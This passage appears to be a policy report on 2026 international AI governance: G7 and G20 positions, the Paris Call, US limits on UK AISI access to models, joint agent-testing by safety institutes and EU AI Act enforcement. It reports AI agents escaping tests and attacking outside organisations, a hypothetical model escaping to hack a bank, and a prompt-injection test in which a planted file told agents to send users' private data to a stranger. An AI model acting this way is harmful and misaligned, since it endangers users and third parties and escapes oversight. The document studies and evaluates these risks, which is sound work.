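The United States also holds the 2026 presidency of the G20, a larger group of major economies that includes China. G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, at the start of September. Their joint statement called on countries to avoid rules that would hinder technological innovation, including innovation that uses AI, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). So this US-led statement mainly urged governments to regulate less.

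Carney, by contrast, urged the United States, China and France to join Canada in regulating AI when he appeared with Macron on the French islands of Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. He also spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board, a name similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, supported the effort, but when reporters asked whether Canada was leading it, he pointed to domestic legislation.

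On 22 September Carney and other leaders signed a statement at the United Nations that asked governments to explore creating an international institution for AI. On the same day Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). It is unclear from his words whether he would also reject a scheme that the United States designed and ran.

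### The French proposal for a G7 group

France proposed something smaller, a high-level G7 group on frontier AI that would have assessed the safety of the most advanced models and exchanged information about risks and incidents. Le Hénanff held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to get the G7 countries to commit to the group, but she told the French Senate on 4 November that the attempt had failed. She said the United States wasn't ready to issue a joint statement with the other six members and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment.

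Politico Europe reported her remarks, and the fullest account of its story is in Greek, in Κουνέλη's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). The French minister is the named source for the refusal, but the American explanation comes from a White House official who spoke to Politico anonymously. The official said that France had proposed a body without a clear remit and that the administration feared needless bureaucracy, and pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force. An English summary, UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), reports the same points.

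After the ministers met online on 20 October, France published its own summary of the meeting. A presidency can issue such a summary without the other members' approval, and the summary binds none of them. The Japanese government released a translation, which *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) describes in detail. The ministers, including the American representative, discussed the dangers from flaws in the models, such as cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that might lead to loss of control, and from deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They also discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market.

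The summary mentions the high-level group only as one of several options. Le Hénanff told the Senate the group would assess models and share reports, but in the summary it would help the G7's existing channels work together, especially during serious, fast-moving events. Either France had already scaled down its proposal by 20 October, or it chose wording that the Americans would find harder to object to.

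Four G7 channels already deal with parts of the problem, one each for digital ministries, national cybersecurity agencies, finance ministries and central banks, and foreign ministries. Suppose the hypothetical Heron escaped a test in California and broke into the payment system of an Italian bank. The cybersecurity agencies would want to know how it got in, the central banks whether other banks were at risk, and the foreign ministries what to say to Washington. A small group with a contact in each channel could bring this information together within hours, whereas officials now have to find one another during the emergency.

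The White House had some grounds for calling the plan vague, because the summary gives the group no budget, membership or powers, and the two French descriptions don't match. But negotiators can fix a vague remit by rewriting it, and in Le Hénanff's account the Americans asked the others to wait instead of offering another text. The concern about bureaucracy is less convincing, because the summary favours using existing work, such as the network of national testing institutes, international standards organisations and the Hiroshima AI Process. That process, which Japan launched in 2023, includes a voluntary system for developers to publish reports on how they manage risks. The number of organisations taking part had grown from 19 in April 2025 to 31 by October 2026.

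It isn't clear which assessment the Americans meant. If they meant the Super Intelligence Force's report, it is due in February 2027, after France's G7 presidency ends. Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December 2026 and said France would meanwhile continue its work within Europe, drawing on INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI, and Inria, a public research institute. No result of the December talks was public in the first days of December.

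### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Five days after her Senate appearance, Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video. Several of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration that doesn't require the G7's unanimous consent. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

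The first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to build on the work of the network of national institutes and cover loss of control, as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also promised to improve early warning of serious incidents and will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

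Under the Call, developers of advanced models also have a duty to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight, and have a way to shut a model down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

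For Heron, this would mean independent experts could examine the model and its maker would have to disclose the risks it knew about. If the experts got 12 dangerous answers, the number might appear in the public repository, where officials in other countries could compare it with results for rival models. But it might also be withheld as sensitive. The Call doesn't set a limit of two dangerous answers or any other number, so the maker could publish the result and release the model anyway.

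Six governments signed the Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies signed, according to the Canadian government's list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Some accounts mention seven companies, which is the number whose executives attended. Four non-profit and research organisations also signed, and the Call remains open to others.

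The United States didn't sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the meeting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China didn't sign either. Google's absence is awkward for Hassabis, who co-founded its AI company, DeepMind, and in June had asked for international cooperation on standards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the Call and the White House Accord. They promised more openness in the Call, since the Accord doesn't require companies to publish any audit results.

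Britain and Japan took part without signing, so only two of the seven G7 members had signed the Call by 10 November. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian list doesn't. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risks and stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

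Critics focused on enforcement. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because the industry's voluntary promises hadn't worked before. Libnanews found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also questions how effective the promises can be without the two countries that lead in AI.

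These criticisms are fair. The Call still has some practical value, because the repository would let outsiders see which companies had submitted to testing and how their models compared. They could also easily see if it was still empty a year from now. The Call's promise of independent testing also doesn't depend on the US government's agreement, as long as the American companies that signed keep to it. The US government could still restrict what those companies share with foreigners, as it did in June.

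### Would allies follow, and does Washington want to lead?

No G7 leader is on record as rejecting American leadership. France continued to seek US participation even after June, and Canada reportedly accepted the idea of an American lead. Part of the reason is that an evaluation framework without the United States, where most frontier labs are based, would miss most of the important models.

But the allies' support seems to depend on what they would get in return. Macron and von der Leyen wanted reliable access, and Carney reportedly wanted something like the Financial Stability Board. Carney has also been hedging. In October he said Canada would not wait for the future of AI to be decided "by those we don't know or by whom we don't trust", and his government later announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere.

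The other six members aren't united against Washington either. Le Hénanff's account implies that all six were ready to sign a G7 statement in October, but only France and Canada signed the Paris Call three weeks later. The two texts differ, though, and a government might want a testing group without wanting to promise new liability rules. Some allies also have their own reasons to avoid a new institution. 春夏冬 points out that Japan benefits when the G7 builds on the Hiroshima process, which Japan already runs, because a new body would start a new contest over its design and leadership.

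Washington's choices follow a clearer pattern:

| Date | Text | What it asks of governments | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2025** | Paris summit declaration | Support "inclusive and sustainable" AI | Refused |
| **29 May 2026** | G7 digital ministers' declaration | Recognise risks and respond in a way that favours innovation | Joined |
| **17 June 2026** | G7 leaders' statement | Study effects on finance, productivity and jobs | Joined |
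| **2 September 2026** | G20 innovation ministers' statement | Avoid rules that hinder innovation | Joined, as host |
| **20 October 2026** | Proposed G7 statement on a high-level group | Share assessments and incident reports | Refused |
| **9 November 2026** | Paris Call | Build a common evaluation framework, publish results, warn of incidents | Attended, did not sign |

In 2026 the United States accepted texts that recognised a problem, ordered a study or discouraged regulation, but did not join the two that would have set up ongoing joint work on testing and incidents.

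One explanation is that the administration dislikes bodies designed by others but might support one of its own. Hassabis's "very positive" reception supports this explanation, as does the request to wait, which isn't a permanent refusal. The administration may also want to settle its domestic policy before negotiating abroad. The other explanation is that it doesn't want any shared body, because it would lose some of the control it has now. The June order showed that Washington can decide overnight who uses an American model, and in a shared body France could dispute that decision.

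The record so far fits the second explanation better. Between the lunch in June and early December, the administration had an offer of leadership from the companies and at least some interest from allies, but it published no proposal for an international testing body. Bessent's presence in Paris suggests that the administration wants to know what the others are planning, but doesn't show that it wants to lead them.

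The United States will set the G7's agenda from January 2027, so it could bring forward its own version of the high-level group or let the French one disappear. Britain takes over the G20 presidency that year, which will give the allies another forum. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the centre of the G20's discussions and has offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews. As host, Britain can choose the topic and circulate a draft, but the G20 also works by consensus, so a joint statement would need both Washington and Beijing to agree.

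## Can the testing institutes of several countries share one model and one set of results?

Governments could share test results without creating a new body or agreeing on a G7 statement, because many of them already have testing institutes. Those institutes have held three joint exercises since 2024. But American companies own most of the important models, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to make even Britain's institute wait.

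### Washington wants the first look

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited two unnamed people, one a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg a day later.

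The senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That gives American defenders a head start on fixing flaws that other countries also need to fix. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. If Washington kept the hypothetical Heron to itself for four weeks, British defenders would start fixing flaws four weeks after American defenders.

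The official also said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, calls it a change of policy. It is hard to tell which is right. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But American testers may have seen that model first.

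Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. It said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. That makes a link to the White House request likely, but Anthropic declined to comment on it.

The British government avoided a public quarrel. Officials played down the effect, and the government stressed in a statement that AISI still worked closely with Washington and both companies. De Zoete wrote that AISI could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", implicitly conceding that it could not test all of them.

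On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) notes that Reuters asked representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and got no immediate response. For a day, the Telegraph was the only source. Then Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said on the record that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives held by King Charles. The claim that Narayan's own lobbying changed Washington's mind still comes from the Telegraph, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats that newspaper's account.

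OpenAI has since given firmer evidence of access. In early December it said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The statement doesn't show whether American officials saw the model first, or whether Anthropic has also resumed sharing its models.

The public dispute lasted less than three weeks, and Washington used a request rather than a law. The companies had good reason to comply, since the government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June. Washington could make the same request again. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The inspection powers that Britain is seeking wouldn't remove this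 problem. If London demanded access to Heron and Washington asked its maker to refuse, the company would have to turn down one of the two governments.

### A network for comparing methods

Britain's access depends on its dealings with the US government and the labs. The institutes also have a common forum, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

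In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. Britain became the network's coordinator. The network now concentrates on how to measure what a model does, which governments can discuss without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributed the new focus to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development" in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

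AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several points the members agreed on in San Diego, including that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat a test and should include estimates of uncertainty. The members didn't agree on how flexible a common report template should be or what evaluators should keep secret.

The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice. It covers the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members plan to work on testing agents next. None of this obliges a member to share a model or to act on another member's findings.

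### What happened when nine members tested agents together

The network's largest published test of agents dates from July 2025. All nine members other than the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the aim was to improve testing methods rather than to rate particular models, and they identify the models only by letters.

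The fraud and leak tests used two models as agents. Model A was large, with unpublished parameters, and Model B was a smaller open-weight model. Each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools for sending messages or moving money. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group involved innocent but risky requests, such as posting a list of tweets, one containing a password.

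Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, Moonshot. Two other models, C and D, judged from the records whether the agents had behaved safely, and people from the institutes then judged the same records. According to the human judges, Model A passed between about 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B passed between 14% and 35%. Overall, the models did slightly better in English, but this was true only of Model A when each was considered separately.

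One institute ran all the main tests, so these differences between languages don't show how far two institutes would disagree about the same model. The scoring gives a better idea. Model C's verdict differed from the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, and Model D's on 23% to 41%. So if one institute had used Model D as its judge and another had used people, they could have disagreed on about 64 of 156 tasks, even if both had run the agent in the same way.

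Some of these disagreements came from plain mistakes by the judge models. In one task an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Other disagreements came from unclear rules. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but some of the judge models passed it because the agent had not finished. The judges were usually more lenient than people, though for Mandarin Chinese they were stricter.

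Annotators also disagreed with one another. They weren't sure whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some marked every case pass or fail while others more often chose "not applicable". Translation added noise, because a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the matching tool. Each result also came from a single run, so some of the variation may be chance.

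Two institutes changed the test itself. South Korea varied Model A's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant difference. France simplified the judge's instructions, which had asked it to work out what kind of task it was looking at even though the testers already knew. The Korean result suggests that institutes needn't match every setting exactly. They would gain more from agreeing beforehand on what counts as a failure.

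The institutes' roles were very unequal. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the published records of this exercise and the network's two earlier ones, a pilot in November 2024 and a test across ten languages in February 2025. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but according to the records, the lead institute ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is a rich country, so lack of money alone doesn't explain this, and it isn't clear from the records whether either country wanted a larger role.

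The division of roles may have affected quality. The judge models disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a member of the network, and Kenya, whose staff could spot errors in Kiswahili, had no control over the scoring instruments. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this caused the errors.

American involvement has also shrunk. The United States helped lead the 2024 pilot but was absent from the agent exercise. It is unclear whether it took part in the February 2025 exercise. Adan and colleagues count it among the participants, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

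### Obstacles to sharing an unreleased model

An exercise on testing methods can use any convenient model. Examining Heron before its launch would be harder, because its maker would probably keep the model on its own servers and let testers connect. Each institute would then have access only as long as the company and the US government allowed it. The institutes would also need proof that they had all tested the same version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than those on the version AISI tested, so an institute that examined only the public model might have reached a milder conclusion.

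Protecting company secrets is the next difficulty. To interpret a result, testers may need to know how the safeguards work or what data the company used, and a rival could use the same information. With ten institutes, the staff of all ten could see the secrets of Heron's maker, and ten different national laws would govern what a public office must disclose. A single confidentiality agreement that all the institutes signed would help, provided it let them warn one another about a danger without asking the company first.

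The institutes have secrets of their own. In a paper that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for being open about a test's purpose and methods but withholding dangerous biological or cyber questions and details of successful jailbreaks. Sharing this material privately among ten institutes is safer than publishing it, but each additional copy makes a held-out test harder to keep secret.

CAISI's tests can produce classified findings, which are harder to share. Four of the network's members, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance and have established ways of exchanging such material. Kenya, which is outside the alliance, might be told only that Heron had failed. The testers could write two reports, one with the secret details and one that any member could read, but the second might not contain enough evidence to justify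 a ban.

Sharing results also depends on the test harness, the software used to run a test. For the 2024 pilot, the network tested one model on two harnesses, Moonshot and Inspect, so that members could discuss how to make such tools work together. OpenAI wants every assessment to disclose the harness, the tools available to the model, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the checks on the results. With that information, a second institute could repeat the test or explain why its own result differed.

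The institutes must also agree on which number to share. AISI's newest cyber test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does secret research. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median as 15.4 hours. A foreign official who saw only the first number would think the model's attacks were typically three times as fast as they were.

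Zero Energy also illustrates what unequal staffing means in practice. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had hoped to use the test for several months, but the first models tested, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. An institute with a handful of engineers couldn't build such a test, let alone replace it so soon. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a result would change, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if those find something.

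Running the test, by contrast, was cheap. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the higher price, ten institutes could each run it ten times for a total of about $43,000, not counting staff and the simulated network. If AISI lent the test to others, a small institute could check a result it could not have produced alone.

The simplest way to pay for building the tests is for each government to fund its own institute, but this gives the richest the most influence. Free access from developers would help the poorer ones, but Adan and colleagues warn that a tester who relies on a company's credits may avoid findings that put the next grant at risk. They want governments and international bodies to provide multi-year funding and dedicated computing power. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a lasting mandate but no documented computing resources of its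 own. A common fund for building tests would probably help it more than another invitation to translate them.

### Three ways to examine Heron

Suppose a full examination of Heron takes one institute three weeks, and its maker wants to launch as soon as possible.

| | Every institute tests alone | One leads and shares its report | Institutes divide the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delay for the developer** | Three weeks if all ten work at once; 30 weeks if they take turns | Three weeks, plus time for others to read the report | Three weeks or less |
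| **Work for the developer** | Ten sets of contracts, accounts and questions | One set | One set for each testing institute |
| **Independence of other governments** | High for those with staff and computing power | Low, unless they can see the records and rerun tests | High for the risk they test, low for the rest |
| **Main danger** | Conflicting results and more leaks | One institute's mistake misleads everyone | A risk that nobody has taken on |

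If every institute tests alone, no government has to trust another's work, but the delay depends heavily on whether they test in sequence or at the same time. The White House's request in September would have had the Americans test first and the British second. With only those two institutes, Heron would wait six weeks, which is longer than the 30 days in Hassabis's plan and almost as long as a leading model typically keeps its lead. A developer would therefore press for simultaneous testing or try to drop some of the testers.

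Having one institute lead is the easiest arrangement for the company, but the other governments would have to trust both the lead's honesty and its engineering. In Zero Energy, a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines meant to block their way. AISI disclosed the error, along with other limits such as the absence of human defenders. A report containing only the word "solved" would have omitted all this. Other governments should therefore insist on the full records of a test and the right to question them.

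Dividing the risks among institutes makes better use of scarce experts. Britain might take cyberattacks, the United States biological weapons, and Singapore and Kenya fraud in several languages. The 2025 exercise already worked partly this way, with separate leads for fraud and cybersecurity. But a real attack on a bank might begin with a fraudulent message and continue with hacking. If one institute tested Heron on fraud and another tested it on hacking, both could miss how well it combines the two. Each government would also depend on foreign institutes for most of its information. If the United States withheld the biological results, Britain would have no substitute.

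It would probably be best for the institutes to divide the main work and have a second institute repeat a sample of each test. Adan and colleagues recommend something similar, in which every participant has direct access to the model, leads at least one part of the work and is free to publish. The repeats could run alongside the main tests, so they might add only a few days for Heron's maker. They would also catch some mistakes that a single team overlooks.

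The United States could lead such a system without doing most of the testing. AISI is much better funded than CAISI and has more experience building difficult tests, so it might be the better choice to run many of them. Only Washington could promise that the other institutes would receive American models on a fixed date, ideally the same day as CAISI. To make that promise, it would have to give up the head start it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to protect in September.

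## How would a US-led body fit with the European Union's AI Act?

Most of the national testing institutes can examine a model only if its developer agrees. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. A US-led body would therefore test American models that the Commission already has legal powers over. Under the Act as it stands, the Commission could use the body's test results as evidence, but it couldn't let an American board decide for it.

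### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models so capable or so widely used that they could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Article 51, in the European Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

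The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the computing power used, benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU.

A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. If the hypothetical Heron has a trillion parameters and its maker trains it on 30 trillion tokens, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁶ calculations, or 18 times the European threshold of 10²⁵. That threshold is low by current standards. A cluster of 100,000 chips that together do 10²⁰ calculations per second would cross it in about 28 hours.

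Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that developers book computing power well in advance, so they usually know before training ends. The Commission may therefore learn of Heron months before Hassabis's body could learn of it from a benchmark score. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept this.

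### What developers owe, and what the Commission can do

*Article 55* requires developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attacking them to find weaknesses. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Act has no pass mark like Heron's limit of two usable answers.

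Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice, which the AI Office helps draw up under Article 56. The European Commission says most of the developers concerned have signed the current code. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that sign that chapter agree to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time it launches, and normally to bring in independent outside evaluators. They also agree to report incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, at least until a European standard replaces the code.

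The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical talks. If these don't settle the matter, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. The AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92, directly or through independent experts, if the company's information is insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigating.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, this access can cover source code, model weights (the parameters) and the computers that run the model, up to everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, because the logs would contain the secret questions used in held-out tests.

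After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk. Under Article 93, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

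The Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. It can then order interim measures, which include keeping a model off the market. This is fairly close to the blocking power that Amodei wants for the US government. But he wants a mandatory test for every powerful model, whereas the Commission needs grounds to suspect that a particular developer has broken the Act.

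### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, and the other covered copyright and training data.

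Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 had received the copyright questions. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, so American testers who want Europe to use their reports can now compare their methods with that guidance.

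In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had been asked about their models, which had attacked outside organisations during tests that summer. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

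On 4 December, unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. There is no public record so far of the Commission fining a developer or restricting a model under these rules.

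The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend to models that escape from tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, also see a gap.

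A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act doesn't apply during testing but becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The definition contains no such exception for models that get out. The Commission can point to Article 55, which covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, but that duty falls only on developers of models that meet the definition. Its case would be much stronger if the escaped model was already on sale in Europe. Otherwise, the companies have a serious argument that the Act doesn't apply, and the courts may have to decide.

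### Heron under both systems

Suppose Heron's maker has signed the EU code and plans to launch in the EU and the US on 1 June. In January, it expects that training will cross the European threshold. The table assumes that Hassabis's plan has reached its mandatory stage. Today, the maker could decline any American review.

| | Hassabis's plan, mandatory stage | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | High benchmark scores | More than 10²⁵ training calculations, other evidence of high-impact capabilities, or designation |
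| **First contact** | 2 May at the earliest, for a full 30-day review | January, within two weeks of knowing that training will cross the line |
| **What the maker hands over** | The model | A notification, then a risk report by launch; access to the model if the Commission demands it |
| **Recipient** | The US standards body, working with federal agencies | The AI Office |
| **Who tests before launch** | The standards body | The maker and usually an outside evaluator |
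| **Launch on 1 June** | Only after a pass | No approval needed |
| **Main sanction** | No access to the US market | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

Suppose the American body asks Heron 200 questions in English, gets two usable answers and passes it. After the launch, the AI Office asks the same questions in Polish and gets 15. The maker could cite its American pass, but the Commission could still ask it to repair the safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw Heron from Europe. American customers could keep using the model in the meantime. The maker would probably fix the problem everywhere, since it would struggle to explain to Americans why only Europeans got the repair.

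If Heron instead fails the test in Washington by giving 12 usable answers, the Act doesn't automatically keep it off the European market. But its maker knows about the danger and has a duty under Article 55 to reduce it. The Commission could demand the American test report under Article 91 and use it to justify a restriction. The Commission might not get the whole report, because US law would prohibit the company from handing over classified findings.

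A dispute over access would be harder to resolve. If the Commission demanded Heron's weights and the US government forbade the maker to share them with foreigners, the company would risk a fine in Europe or a penalty at home. It could avoid this choice by not selling Heron in the EU. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export controls, and an anonymous EU official admitted this could happen again. European officials have since discussed access with Washington, but the Act can't oblige the US government to allow it.

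The two systems would also cover different models. Imagine Wren, a small model trained to find software flaws. Training Wren, which has 60 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the European threshold. Wren could still score high enough to count as frontier-class in the United States. Its developer might have to notify the Commission because of Wren's capabilities, but Article 51 sets no score at which that duty begins. If the developer did not notify the Commission, the Commission would have to notice Wren and designate it.

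Ox is a larger but older model with 400 billion parameters that mostly translates business letters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, although Ox might score far below an American benchmark threshold.

Real models raise the same problem. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is almost exactly at the EU's training compute threshold, while Grok 4, which scores slightly lower, is far above it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It would also help if the American body told the AI Office which models it had classed as frontier, because the AI Office could then examine Wren without first having to identify it.

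### Four ways to work together

The weakest form of coordination is to exchange incident reports. If Heron broke into a Belgian hospital's network, its maker would report to the AI Office, which could warn the American body. The Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information, but Article 78 lets it share such information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with it. The two sides could exchange general warnings immediately but would need such an arrangement to share confidential details. The American body would also need incident reports of its own to share, and US law doesn't yet place a general federal duty on developers to report AI incidents.

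Accepting American test reports as evidence goes further, and the Act already permits it. Heron's maker could include a CAISI report in its risk report or submit it as part of its alternative means of compliance. The Commission would decide how much weight to give it. A report that described the test harness, the safeguards and the failed attempts could save the AI Office weeks of work. A report that gave only a pass result would save it very little, because the Commission couldn't tell, for example, whether the testers had asked questions in Polish.

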